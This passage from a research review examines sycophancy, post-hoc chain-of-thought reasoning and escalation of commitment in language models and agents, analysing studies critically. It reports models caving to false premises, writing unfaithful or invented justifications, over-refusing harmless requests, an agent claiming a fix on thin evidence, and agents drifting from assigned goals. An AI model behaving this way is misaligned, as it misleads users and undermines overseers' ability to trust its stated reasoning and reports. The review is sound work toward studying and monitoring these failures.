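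In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a probe distinguished sycophantic anchors from sentences that tipped the model towards the right answer with 84.6% balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on the two types, so guessing scores 50%. The probe scored 77.5% when distinguishing the anchors from neutral sentences, which are most of what a monitor would encounter. In the Falcon model, a simple classifier that used only the words beat the probe by 8.7 points.

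Duszenko and colleagues conclude that agreement builds up during the reasoning and that the prompt does not determine it. Their Llama results support this, since probe accuracy rose from 55.1% at the end of the prompt to 72.9% at the anchor. In the smallest Qwen model, it rose only from 68.3% to 76.8%, so about two-thirds of the final signal above chance was present before that model had written anything.

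An anchor resembles a commitment, because the model writes a sentence and then continues in line with it. But the model often seems to recover afterwards. The researchers counted 1,462 sycophantic anchors in 509 Llama responses, nearly three per response. Accuracy can fall by 50 points at most twice without rising in between, so many of the drops must have been followed by a recovery. Agreement becomes more likely after an anchor, but the method does not show that it becomes hard to reverse. The experiment also did not present the same sentence to the model as someone else's. An anchor often contains an argument, which might mislead the model no matter who wrote it, as wrong drafts from other models did in the work of Cheng and colleagues.

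### False premises in later turns

*MM-Snowball* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens after a user introduces a false premise. Each of its 2,000 dialogues has six turns about a picture. The third question assumes something that the picture contradicts, such as by asking why an animal that isn't there is running. The fourth question refers back to the false detail, and the fifth asks the model to draw a conclusion from it. In the last turn, the user tells the model to look at the picture again. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the eleven models.

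| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 3: false premise | Turn 4: reference back | Turn 5: conclusion | Turn 6: look again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 61.4 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 33.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 60.0 | 57.0 | 26.7 | 9.4 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3 | 51.0 | 24.3 | 10.6 | 74.4 |
| GPT-5 | 68.0 | 46.7 | 51.9 | 49.4 | 77.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 65.1 | 61.3 | 59.5 | 65.2 | 76.4 |

Jiang and colleagues attribute the collapse in the middle turns to models staying consistent with a polluted history. But the fourth and fifth questions repeat the user's premise, so a model that follows the user at every turn would produce the same pattern. The questions also differ from turn to turn and may not be equally hard.

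The Gemini results suggest some movement in the opposite direction. The model was right in 51.0% of dialogues at turn 3 but only 10.6% at turn 5, so in at least 40% of dialogues it first rejected the false premise and later accepted it. Jiang and colleagues do not specify whether the history contained the model's own answers. If it did, the model was conceding late in these dialogues rather than defending an earlier concession.

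Errors clustered within dialogues. GPT-5 answered turns 3, 4 and 5 all correctly in 23.3% of cases, compared with the 12.0% expected if errors occurred at the same rates but independently. Snowballing would produce this clustering, but so would a mix of easy and difficult pictures.

Lack of knowledge is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025), models that had failed to challenge a false assumption identified it as false 51% to 75% of the time when asked about it directly.

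Longer conversations don't affect all models in the same way. *TRUTH DECAY* (2025) reported that a Llama model's accuracy fell from 29.3% to 5.1% over repeated follow-ups. It suggested that models anchor on their earlier responses, but did not isolate that cause. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) found that models reasoning about images showed less sycophantic reasoning under multi-turn pressure than in a single turn on all but one dataset. Au and Noronha (2026), in *Beyond Social Pressure*, followed models from a single philosophical challenge to a longer debate. Llama 3.3 70B returned towards its original position in 47.0% of cases and moved further away in 10.7%, while Nemotron 3 Super returned towards its original position in 11.8% and moved further away in 31.6%. The longer debate began with the model stating its position, which may have helped Llama hold it, but the debate also contained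 a further argument.

### When the user takes it back

A user who retracts a claim no longer holds the false view, so a model that defers to the user should drop it too. Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, tested this with seven downloadable models on two sets of 500 questions. A user argued for a wrong answer with growing insistence and then asked the model to ignore the earlier pressure. The measure compares the probability of that wrong answer $w$ afterwards with its probability in a clean conversation:

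$$\Delta = P(w \mid \text{pressure, then reset}) - P(w \mid \text{clean conversation}).$$

On a difficult exam, Mistral-7B gave the wrong answer a probability of 9.1% in a clean conversation, 91.5% under pressure and 75.0% after the reset. Qwen2.5-7B recovered almost completely on questions about common misconceptions, where the probability was 9.6% in a clean conversation, 92.6% under pressure and 10.7% after the reset. The average difference in the wrong answer's probability between the reset and clean conversations was 30.3 points.

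Having the user explicitly admit the error did not help much more. It led to recovery, by a strict standard, in only 2 of the 14 combinations of model and question set, while deleting the history of pressure did so in all 14. Deference to the user's current view therefore can't fully explain how these models behave.

The user's repeated claims remain a possible explanation, alongside the model's tendency to stay consistent with its own answers, because the transcript still contained both. Shnaidman states that the experiment can't separate the two. When the false answer was merely in the context, without a user pressing for it, the difference was 4.6 to 16.5 points, so text can evidently have an effect without pressure or a concession.

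An error can also persist for other reasons. Tran followed 81 wrong answers that Qwen2.5-7B had repeated when asked again. Starting a new chat, which contained no earlier answer to be consistent with, corrected none of them. Telling the model the right answer corrected 75 to 95%, depending on the wording.

### The missing comparison

Separating deference from commitment requires changing the model's words while keeping the user's. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) replayed 2,973 conversations about ordinary tasks, such as coding and mathematics, in which the user reveals the instructions bit by bit. It kept the user's messages but replaced the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged". The average score rose by 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a smaller controlled sample, the score rose by 0.069 with short replacements and by 0.068 with replacements as long as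 the originals, so a shorter context does not explain the gain.

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) likewise found that removing the model's earlier replies from the history partly restored its performance in multi-turn mathematics. A model's own replies can therefore hurt its performance, but in these experiments they did not follow a user's false claim. The researchers also did not test whether the same words would do less harm if they were attributed to someone else.

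In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) presented eight models with moral dilemmas and an invented previous answer that the model did not favour. They attributed this answer to the model itself, the user or another AI. GPT-4o adopted it in 91% of cases when it was supposedly GPT-4o's own, 44% when it was the user's and 17% when it was another AI's. The difference was smaller in newer models, and GPT-5.4 adopted its own supposed answer only 5 points more often than another AI's. *Who Flips?* (2026) found a similar effect with arguments against a model's answer. Seven models changed their answers 7.1 points more often, on average, when told that the argument came from their own earlier output than when it was presented anonymously.

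Wang and Koch then tested whether the adopted positions survived a counter-argument. In seven of the eight models, 26 to 47% of them did, and the supposed author made no significant difference. They conclude that a model defends a position because it committed to that position a round earlier. But the counter-argument came in a separate request that repeated the invented answer and left out the model's own choice, so the context contained no such commitment to defend.

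The lack of an authorship effect is also hard to interpret because the test included only positions that the model had adopted. GPT-4o adopted few of the positions attributed to another AI. Those were presumably the ones it already found most acceptable, so they should have survived more often. Equal survival rates could therefore hide an advantage for positions attributed to GPT-4o itself.

No study seems to have run the decisive comparison yet. It would apply the three-condition measure to a real concession, keep every user message the same, and count how often the model defends the error.

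### What a new user would reveal

In another test, a second user would join the conversation after the model has switched to Venus and say that the Red Planet is Jupiter. Jupiter is a better choice than Mars because a model might return to Mars simply by remembering the right answer. The table gives the predictions of three accounts. Predictions in the first column are relative to a model that never made the concession, and those in the other two columns are relative to the unedited conversation.

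| Account | New user says Jupiter | Delete the concession | Attribute the concession to another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference to the current speaker | Switches to Jupiter just as often | No change | No change |
| Influence of any text in the context | Keeps Venus more often | Keeps Venus less often | No change |
| Commitment to its own words | Keeps Venus more often | Keeps Venus less often | Keeps Venus less often |

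If the model defers specifically to the first user, it should also keep Venus when the new user objects, so adding a new user can't settle the question alone. Under this explanation, though, deleting the model's concession should make no difference. The experimenter would also have to blank out the model's original answer, since "Mars" is a commitment too, and state clearly that a different person is speaking, because a chat transcript normally gives all human messages the same label.

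Results from model activations suggest that the new user would have considerable influence. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) describes a shared component of the activations that responds to endorsement by different kinds of speaker, and a smaller one that distinguishes deference to a source from agreement with the user. Strengthening a direction fitted to authoritative sources on trivia questions also made models give in more often to users in long debates. If the new user activates the shared component, the model may move towards Jupiter even though its earlier concession favours Venus. Counting how often the model switches would then underestimate how strongly the concession commits it to Venus.

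## Is written reasoning a defence of an answer already chosen?

When a model explains why Venus is red, it is defending an answer already in the conversation. But a model's reasoning can be one-sided even before it has written an answer, as in the two phone comparisons.

### Where the answer comes in

Post-hoc reasoning can arise in three ways. In the simplest, the model writes its answer first and explains it afterwards, as GPT-4 did when it began with "No" and then made up a factorisation. In this case the order of the text is enough to show that the reasoning is post-hoc, because an explanation can't influence a decision that the model had to write first. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) uses this order as a test for models that choose actions from images. The decision is a token commitment, and the model writes the explanation with that decision already in its context.

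A model may also have a latent commitment, meaning that it settled on an answer internally before it started writing its reasoning. Because the text doesn't state the answer until the end, any bias towards it has to come from the model's activations rather than from consistency with an answer already written.

A conclusion may instead form partway through the reasoning and govern the rest. The commitment is latent until the model writes the conclusion down, when it becomes a token commitment. The sycophantic anchors in the previous section may work this way.

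Reasoning written to defend an answer the model had already chosen before writing can look just like reasoning that produced the answer, because the answer comes last in both. To tell them apart, researchers have to change the question, change the reasoning or examine the model's internals.

### Good arguments for contradictory answers

Early studies tested this by changing the question or the model's written reasoning. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, and their reasoning argued for A without mentioning the pattern. Planted biases like this one lowered accuracy by as much as 36% on a set of 13 tasks.

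Lanham and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut a model's reasoning short or inserted a mistake, then counted how often the answer changed. The results varied widely between tasks, and on most tasks larger models' answers depended less on the written reasoning. Both studies used models that are now obsolete, but later researchers still use their methods.

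In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) used prompts without a planted bias, asking models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. Models sometimes systematically answered yes to both, which is contradictory, and wrote a coherent argument each time. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o-mini and 7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but 0.37% for the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking.

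Contradictory pairs show that something other than the stated argument affects the answer, such as a general leaning towards "yes". They don't show when it takes effect. The leaning could determine the answer before the reasoning starts or affect a single step partway through.

### Reading the answer before the reasoning

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* uses activations to test whether a model has an answer before it starts reasoning. The researchers gave five small chat models, two Gemma 2 and three Qwen 2.5, four kinds of yes-or-no question. The models had to spot anachronisms, check simple logical deductions, judge whether an action is socially acceptable, and judge whether a sentence about sport is plausible. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers recorded the activations at the final colon, just before the reasoning began.

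Their probe is about as simple as a probe can be. They took 500 training questions, averaged the activations for those that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted:

$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}.$$

The result $w$ is a direction in activation space. The score for a new question is the cosine of the angle between $w$ and the question's activations $x$, and a high score predicts "yes". The researchers shuffled which answer was option A and which was B, so the probe couldn't succeed by predicting a letter. They measured success by AUC, the statistic from the code reviews, which here is how often a "yes" question scores higher than a "no" question.

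The AUC was at least 0.988 for every model on anachronisms and social judgements. It ranged from 0.81 to 0.96 on sport and from 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction. Logical deduction was also the task where reasoning helped most. For example, reasoning raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6% on logical deduction, but only from 87.4% to 87.8% on anachronisms. This suggests that the models work out deductions while they write, but recognise anachronisms, such as an iPhone at Iwo Jima, immediately.

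Within logical deduction, however, the pattern is reversed. Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning and had the most readable early answer, with an AUC of 0.88. Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the lowest AUC. A more capable model probably makes a better first guess and makes better use of its reasoning. A readable early answer therefore doesn't mean that the reasoning has no effect on the final answer.

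### Pushing the answer the other way

A probe can predict an answer from information that the model never uses. To test whether the direction $w$ matters, the researchers added a multiple of it to the activations at every token after the prompt,

$$\tilde{x}_t = x_t + \alpha w,$$

where a positive $\alpha$ pushes towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". Any large enough push might disrupt a model and change its answers. As a control, they therefore pushed equally hard in random directions at right angles to $w$.

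Pushing along $w$ flipped more answers than pushing in random directions, the control, in every model and task. The flip rate for random directions tended to level off around 50%, as we would expect if the models were guessing. The difference was clearest in the largest models, mainly because random pushes affected them less.

The reasoning often changed along with the answer. When the researchers pushed a model towards calling a sentence about Lionel Messi plausible, it wrote that Messi is a basketball player. In other cases, the reasoning stayed correct but the answer contradicted it. When Gemma 2 2B was pushed towards "no", it repeated that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then rejected the statement that they were.

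Invented premises properly supported the new answer in only a minority of cases. GPT-5-mini classified the reasoning behind a random sample of 200 flipped answers. It found false premises that supported the answer in 47 cases, true premises that didn't support it in 40, and false premises that didn't support it in 108. The sample includes answers produced under strong pushes that left some models writing nonsense.

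The test also doesn't show where the push takes effect, because the researchers kept adding $w$ while the model wrote its final answer. Some of the flips may therefore come from a direct push towards the word "yes" or "no". The researchers acknowledge this and suggest that future work stop the push before the final answer.

### A wrong argument can win

If a latent commitment governs the reasoning, changing the reasoning should have little effect on the answer. To test this, the researchers replaced the reasoning behind 50 correct answers per model and task with an ellipsis. Separately, they had GPT-5 make small changes to the model's reasoning, such as adding a "not", so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it. The model answered again after each change. The table shows the lowest and highest figures across the five models.

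| Task | AUC before reasoning | Answers changed, reasoning removed | Answers changed, wrong reasoning inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social judgements | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sport | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

On anachronisms, the probe decoded the answer almost perfectly, and the models rarely needed their reasoning to reach it. Yet inserting a wrong argument changed the answer more than half the time in every model. Text in the context can therefore override a latent commitment, even a correct one that the model can reach without written reasoning.

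This complicates the common-cause hypothesis. As with the forged note, latent and token commitments had opposing effects, so a remedy that weakens one might strengthen the other. A model that relied less on its written reasoning would be less likely to follow a wrong argument, but also more likely to ignore its own correct working.

How well a probe can read an answer is also a poor guide to how easily the answer can be overturned. The probe read social judgements as well as anachronisms, but the wrong argument overturned far fewer of the social judgements. A weak probe result doesn't show that a model needs its reasoning either. On logical deduction, the probe at the colon had an AUC of only 0.69 for Qwen 2.5 3B, yet removing the reasoning changed none of the model's 50 answers. The model could evidently reach them from the question alone.

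The experiment put the inserted arguments in the model's own turn and had no version that attributed them to someone else, so their influence may have nothing to do with authorship, as with the wrong drafts in Cheng and colleagues' experiment. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, comes closer to testing whether authorship matters. He had three versions of Olmo-3-7B, from successive stages of training, solve additions after reading their own reasoning or another version's. Accuracy depended on which version had written the reasoning, but hardly at all on which was reading it. The versions showed no sign of using their own reasoning better than another's, though they are closely related and may not differ enough for authorship to matter.

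### Tool calls in reasoning models

The five models in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* are not reasoning models. When the researchers repeated the experiment on a reasoning model, GPT-OSS-20B, the early answer was much harder to read on every task except anachronisms, and even on that task steering hardly changed the answers. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning makes a model rely more on what it writes.

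Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found stronger early signals for a different kind of decision. Two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, had to decide whether to call a tool, such as a weather service, or reply without one. Before the first word of reasoning, a probe could predict the decision with an AUC above 0.9 for both models on two benchmarks.

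At the strongest setting, steering flipped 11% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction of steering. In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool available set the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play music. When steered towards calling a tool, it produced reasoning that led to setting the volume to 100. On the same benchmark, two judge models gave matching classifications for 58 of Qwen's flips towards a tool call. In 53 of those, they found that the model had invented facts, settings or intentions to support the call.

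Many decisions resisted the push, however. Steering also flipped fewer of Qwen's decisions when the researchers switched off its reasoning. On the first benchmark, pushing it towards a tool call flipped 62% of decisions with reasoning and 29% without. If reasoning only defended an earlier choice, switching it off should have made no difference to how easily the decision flipped. The researchers applied the push throughout the reasoning, so the model may have written biased steps and then followed them, which would make the written reasoning part of the cause.

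Whether to call a tool may also be unusually easy to decide early. The decision depends largely on whether the prompt lists a suitable tool, which a model can often detect without reasoning.

### When does the answer settle?

Researchers can also track a model's answer throughout its reasoning. They cut the text off after each sentence, insert the marker that ends the model's thinking, and make the model answer immediately. These forced answers show when the answer stops changing.

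Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, did this with Qwen3 models. Qwen3-4B changed its answer in only 32% of cases, and wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. How often the models changed their answer varied widely by task. They almost never changed it when choosing between tools, which fits the early signals that Esakkiraja and colleagues found, but they changed it about half the time on multiple-choice questions. Brief flips to another answer and back were also common, and the researchers filtered these out as noise.

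*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B from unfinished reasoning. One is a probe on the model's activations. The other is a second model that reads only the text to detect whether the reasoning has reached an answer. How early the answer can be predicted depends heavily on the difficulty of the question. On MMLU-Redux, a set of exam questions that mostly test recall, the probe was accurate almost from the start, long before the answer could be predicted from the text. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, both methods started near chance and improved gradually.

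The researchers summarise this as the difference in how fast the two predictions improve, where zero means they improve at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the easy questions and 0.012 on the hard ones. For GPT-OSS-120B, it fell only from 0.435 to 0.227, so its text still lagged behind its activations on the hard questions.

Difficulty depends on the model as well as the question. In smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, the answers to the easy questions became readable later. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, started near chance.

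DeepSeek-R1's replies to two of the easier questions show the contrast. Asked what "New World Order" meant, the model went through all four options three times, although the probe's confidence was over 90% from the first step. Asked what a line of Python prints, it initially favoured the answer for an old version of the language. At step 38, its reasoning took into account that the question specified a newer version, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to another answer.

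Turning points like this one, where a model backtracks or reconsiders, were about half as common per step when the probe was confident throughout. Words such as "wait" therefore sometimes reflect real uncertainty, at least in DeepSeek-R1.

### After the turning point

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the sentence in a model's reasoning at which it settles on an answer. To study only cases in which the model needed its reasoning, they excluded questions that it answered correctly without any. Confidence in the answer usually jumped at a single sentence, which they call the commitment boundary. In GPT-OSS-20B, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the next largest. The boundary came after 13 to 23% of the reasoning in Gemma 4 and after 43 to 68% in GPT-OSS-20B.

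The rest of the reasoning rarely changed the answer, although it often contained apparent doubts and checks. To test its influence, the researchers altered numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning on competition mathematics. When they changed a fifth of the numbers, the answer stayed the same in 61% of cases if the changes came before the boundary and in 95% if they came after it.

This comparison exaggerates the difference. When the researchers changed the later numbers, the model could still see its correct working from before the boundary, but when they changed the earlier ones, it had no correct copy to use. The later text also affected the answer. When they changed half of its numbers, the answer stayed the same in only 72% of cases.

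A check can be useful even if it doesn't change the answer. If a model's sum is correct, successful checking and empty repetition should both leave it unchanged. Their results differ only when the answer is wrong and the check could catch the mistake.

A model can also drop an answer it was confident in. Before the boundary, GPT-OSS-20B often gave other answers that it later dropped, and it had assigned them an average probability of 69%. These were forced answers, which the model may never have written in its reasoning, so they don't show how easily it drops a conclusion it has written down. The tests also don't separate the effect of a written conclusion from the effect of the working that led to it. That would require deleting the conclusion and leaving the working in place.

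Puzzles with several valid solutions come closer to isolating commitment, because correctness doesn't favour one solution over another. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) cut the reasoning of three models at different points and had them continue from each point repeatedly. The share of continuations that ended in the original solution typically reached 90% somewhere between 40 and 80% of the way through the reasoning. It jumped when the model first tried out a value. A written trial therefore seems to steer what follows, although a sensible search also keeps a trial value until it fails.

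Findings differ on whether the model or the task matters more. Scalena and colleagues found larger differences between model families. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, found larger differences between tasks across nine models and seven benchmarks. Question selection may explain part of the disagreement, since Scalena and colleagues removed questions that models could answer without reasoning, which also removed much of the variation in difficulty.

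Li and colleagues checked at each step whether the model internally favoured the right answer and whether the text had already stated it. The two matched on 61.9% of steps. For Qwen2.5-32B, they matched on 89.7% of steps on one set of exam questions and 4.4% on a planning task. In 58% of the mismatches the researchers classified, the model's internal answer was already stable while the written reasoning continued.

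Both criteria are loose. A probability of 30% for the right answer counts as internal commitment, although thresholds from 10 to 50% gave similar results. The text counts as having reached the answer as soon as the answer appears in it, even if the model is only listing the options.

### A decision that forms late

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, studied a decision that seems to form at the end of the reasoning. Their model, Qwen3-8B, follows a group conversation and decides whether to speak up, for instance to correct a wrong deadline, or stay silent. Before the reasoning began, a probe predicted the decision with an AUC of 0.66, hardly better than the 0.63 of a simple classifier that saw only the words of the conversation. The probe's AUC was still between 0.64 and 0.68 after a quarter, half and three-quarters of the reasoning, but it was 0.976 at the end.

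In another version of the same model, trained to decide without reasoning, the decision could be predicted with an AUC of 0.997 before the model wrote anything, so an early decision was easy to detect when there was one. Without reasoning, the original Qwen3-8B spoke up at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, compared with 23.2% when it reasoned first. Its reasoning can therefore hardly be a defence of the decision it would have made without reasoning.

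Mendi and Bent tested only four points in the reasoning, on 196 examples built from short reconstructed scenes. With full conversations, the probe detected a modest early signal. The jump at the end may also partly reflect the text itself, since the model has just written out its argument and is about to state the decision.

### A forecast is not a decision

Even a perfect early probe would not prove that the reasoning is a rationalisation. Suppose a model makes a quick guess that is right 90% of the time, then ignores it and works out an answer that is right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, then on yes-or-no questions the guess and the answer agree with probability

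$$0.90 \times 0.95 + 0.10 \times 0.05 = 0.86.$$

A probe that read the guess would predict the final answer 86% of the time, although the guess had no influence on it. Esakkiraja and colleagues report that the decisions their probes read before and after the reasoning agreed in over 80% of cases. That figure alone is compatible with the reasoning fully determining the answer, so the evidence that the early decision influences the answer has to come from the steering results.

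Questions that the model gets wrong are more informative, because a guess and an independent calculation would often produce different wrong answers. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) examined 102 exam questions that Qwen3-8B had answered incorrectly. A probe applied to the unfinished reasoning predicted the model's wrong answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5% of the time. The probe was therefore tracking the model's eventual answer rather than the correct one. But a misconception that affected both the early activations and the later reasoning could produce the same result.

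A probe may also pick up a word that the model is just about to write. Han and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several named candidates and stopped it just before it first mentioned a wrong one. A probe trained to predict the next name was right 96.6% of the time. One trained to predict the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected by chance. The final-answer probe was still at chance sixteen tokens before the model stated its answer in the conclusion, but it was right 85.7% of the time one token before.

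This problem does not explain every early answer. In the experiment with Qwen3-8B, probes could read the final answer more easily than the next option the model would mention, and could do so before the model had mentioned any option. The two experiments used different models, tasks and probes, and an attempt to find out which difference mattered failed because some probes did not train properly.

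Information can also be present in a model without controlling its output. Dalton found that probes could read the carries in addition problems, the digits passed from one column to the next, from Olmo-3-7B's activations. In 64 tests, he replaced the activations with ones from a sum with the opposite carry, and the model never gave the answer that the new carry implied. A more elaborate method succeeded in at most 12.5% of cases. The model may store the carry in a form that these methods can't change, or it may not use the copy that the probes read.

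An early answer may be a good one. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) distinguishes when a model's preference becomes stable from whether it is correct. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) notes that some requests are clear enough for a model to decide correctly at once, but concludes that in four current reasoning models, thinking largely rationalises a decision to comply or refuse.

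Its own results complicate that conclusion. Compared with answering directly, thinking made three of the models too ready to comply with harmful requests and made GPT-OSS-20B too ready to refuse harmless ones. Thinking changed some decisions, though it did not improve them overall, so it was not always merely a defence of the original decision.

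## Why do agents carry on with a failing plan?

A chatbot that settles on a wrong answer produces misleading text. An agent also acts on its answer, and each action changes the files, accounts or money it has to work with next. A long run of failed attempts looks like escalation of commitment, but to establish this, researchers have to show that the agent continues because of what it has already done, and not because it still has reason to expect success or has no way to stop.

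### How an early plan stays in force

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix an online shop's price test, which fails in 30% of runs. The agent sees that the site keeps recent prices in a cache and writes in its plan that the cache must be out of date. The test actually fails because another test sometimes overwrites the price file.

The plan stays in the context, so the model processes it again before every command. The agent makes the site clear its cache, runs the test once and sees it pass. But the test would have passed 70% of the time anyway. If the agent gave its theory a 50% chance beforehand, and a correct theory guarantees a pass, the probability should now be

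$$\frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.7} = 0.59.$$

Reaching 96% would take nine passes in a row. An agent that writes "fixed" after one pass has committed itself further on very little evidence.

When the failure returns, the plan determines where the agent looks. The agent opens the cache code, logs what the cache does and searches for places where the site doesn't clear it. None of this can reveal the other test. Such selective evidence would mislead even an agent that weighed it perfectly, so commitment pressure isn't needed to explain why the search goes wrong.

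When the context fills up, the software has the model write a summary and continue from that, a step called compaction. If the summary reads "cache bug mostly fixed, one case left", it presents a guess as a fact, and the test results that might have cast doubt on it are no longer in the context. The agent's edits also remain in the program and make the cache look like the centre of the problem.

### Cutting losses

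The best evidence against escalation in language models comes from the investment task that Staw used on people. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) gave this task to o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI. The model played a financial executive and put $10 million into one of a company's two divisions. It then learned how that division had done over the next five years and split another $20 million between the two. In other trials, a predecessor had made the first investment. The table shows the average amount that went to the division chosen first, with 500 trials per cell.

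| Results of the first investment | Model chose the division | Predecessor chose the division |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | $4.65m | $5.18m |
| Good | $14.41m | $14.19m |

After bad results, o4-mini gave the division less than a quarter of the new money when it had made the first decision itself, and slightly more when it hadn't. The first of these figures, in the upper left, is the lowest in the table, whereas escalation would have made it unusually high.

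The difference of $0.53 million is too small and too confounded to show that models judge their own decisions more harshly. When the model had made the first choice, the prompt also included a warning that senior management was watching and that its job depended on sound judgement. The predecessor's choice of division was random, while the model chose a division using ten years of financial data, so the two columns may cover different mixes of divisions. The case also comes from a famous experiment, which o4-mini may have recognised.

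These points do not make the result evidence for escalation. The model had a commitment in its context, along with clear figures showing that the commitment had gone badly, and it moved most of the money elsewhere. The coding agent in the example has a harder task, because a test that passes 70% of the time is a less clear sign that the plan is failing.

Barkett and colleagues also made o4-mini an adviser to a vice-president who proposed either to reinvest in the same division or to switch. After bad results, o4-mini did not support reinvestment in any of 500 trials. The other figures are hard to interpret because the paper sometimes uses "support" to mean agreeing with the proposal and sometimes to mean favouring escalation.

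### A discussion and a role-play

Two further experiments seem to show the reverse. In one, a pair of agents discussed the second investment for three rounds after bad results. Barkett and colleagues report escalation in 249 of 251 discussions between equals (99.2%), and in 115 of 249 (46.2%) when one agent made the decision and the other only advised.

These figures may be wrong. They add up to 364 cases of escalation, so if the hierarchy made no difference, we would expect about 182 in each condition. The paper puts the expected number at about 68, which is half of the 136 cases without escalation. Either that sentence contains a mistake or the labels for escalation and no escalation are reversed, in which case equals almost never escalated. The discussion section doesn't settle the matter, since it calls the model's behaviour in this experiment rational in one paragraph and warns of near-universal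 escalation in another.

Even if the 99.2% figure is correct, the experiment doesn't isolate a model's commitment to its own decision. Each agent also read the other's proposals, and models often give too much weight to another speaker's suggestions. Two agents that agree too readily could settle on the failing division without either defending an earlier choice.

In the other experiment, o4-mini played a finance executive who had championed one division for over twenty years. That division was declining and a rival was gaining. The executive's stock options depended on the failing division, and the prompt also described a divorce, a child's tuition fees and a threat to the executive's job. Across 2,000 trials, the model gave the failing division an average of 68.95% of a $50 million budget. It gave at least 60% in 97.45% of trials.

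This setup does not test commitment to the model's own earlier output, because the model made only one decision. The twenty years of support existed only in the description of the character, and a model that plays a stubborn executive convincingly is following its instructions. The character also stood to gain from continuing to fund the division, so some of the spending may have reflected self-interest rather than escalation.

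Barkett and colleagues compared the result with an even split, but the model might not choose one even without the backstory. A better comparison would keep the financial position and the personal troubles and remove only the history of support. To test the model's own commitment, the experimenter would have to let it make the earlier decisions itself.

### Inheriting another agent's drift

An agent can also stray from its goal gradually. Researchers call this goal drift. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, studied it in a simulated hedge fund, where the system prompt told an agent to maximise profit. Messages from stakeholders pressed the agent to protect the environment instead, and the available stocks served one aim or the other but never both. The researchers measured drift as

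$$D = 0.5 - 0.5 \times \frac{B_{\text{goal}} - B_{\text{other}}}{B_{\text{total}}},$$

where $B_{\text{goal}}$ is the money in stocks that serve the assigned goal and $B_{\text{other}}$ the money in stocks that serve the competing one. If the agent has invested everything, $D$ is simply the share in the wrong stocks. An agent with three-quarters of its money in them scores 0.75.

GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, drifted under this pressure. The newer models hardly drifted from the goal over 30 steps. The researchers then took a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, placed it in a newer model's context as that model's own history, and let the newer model manage the fund for ten more steps.

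In a different test, each model continued from its own history. After it had pursued profit for 15 steps, the researchers rewrote the original system prompt to make cutting emissions the goal. They counted a model as having switched if its investments over the next ten steps mostly followed the new goal. The table summarises both tests, and "thinking" marks versions that reason before they act.

| Model | After GPT-4o-mini's drift | New goal after its own history |
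|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Recovered | Switched |
| GPT-5-mini | Recovered | Switched |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Adopted the drift | Switched |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | Named the goal, recovered only partly | Switched |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Did not recover consistently | Kept to the old goal |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | Named the goal, recovered only partly | Usually switched |
| Qwen3-235B | Adopted the drift | Kept to the old goal |

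A model that resists pressure can therefore still fail to recover from drift. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B held their goal when they had a clean record of pursuing it, but gave it up when the record showed an agent that had already abandoned it. Both results are consistent with a model continuing whatever pattern its context contains.

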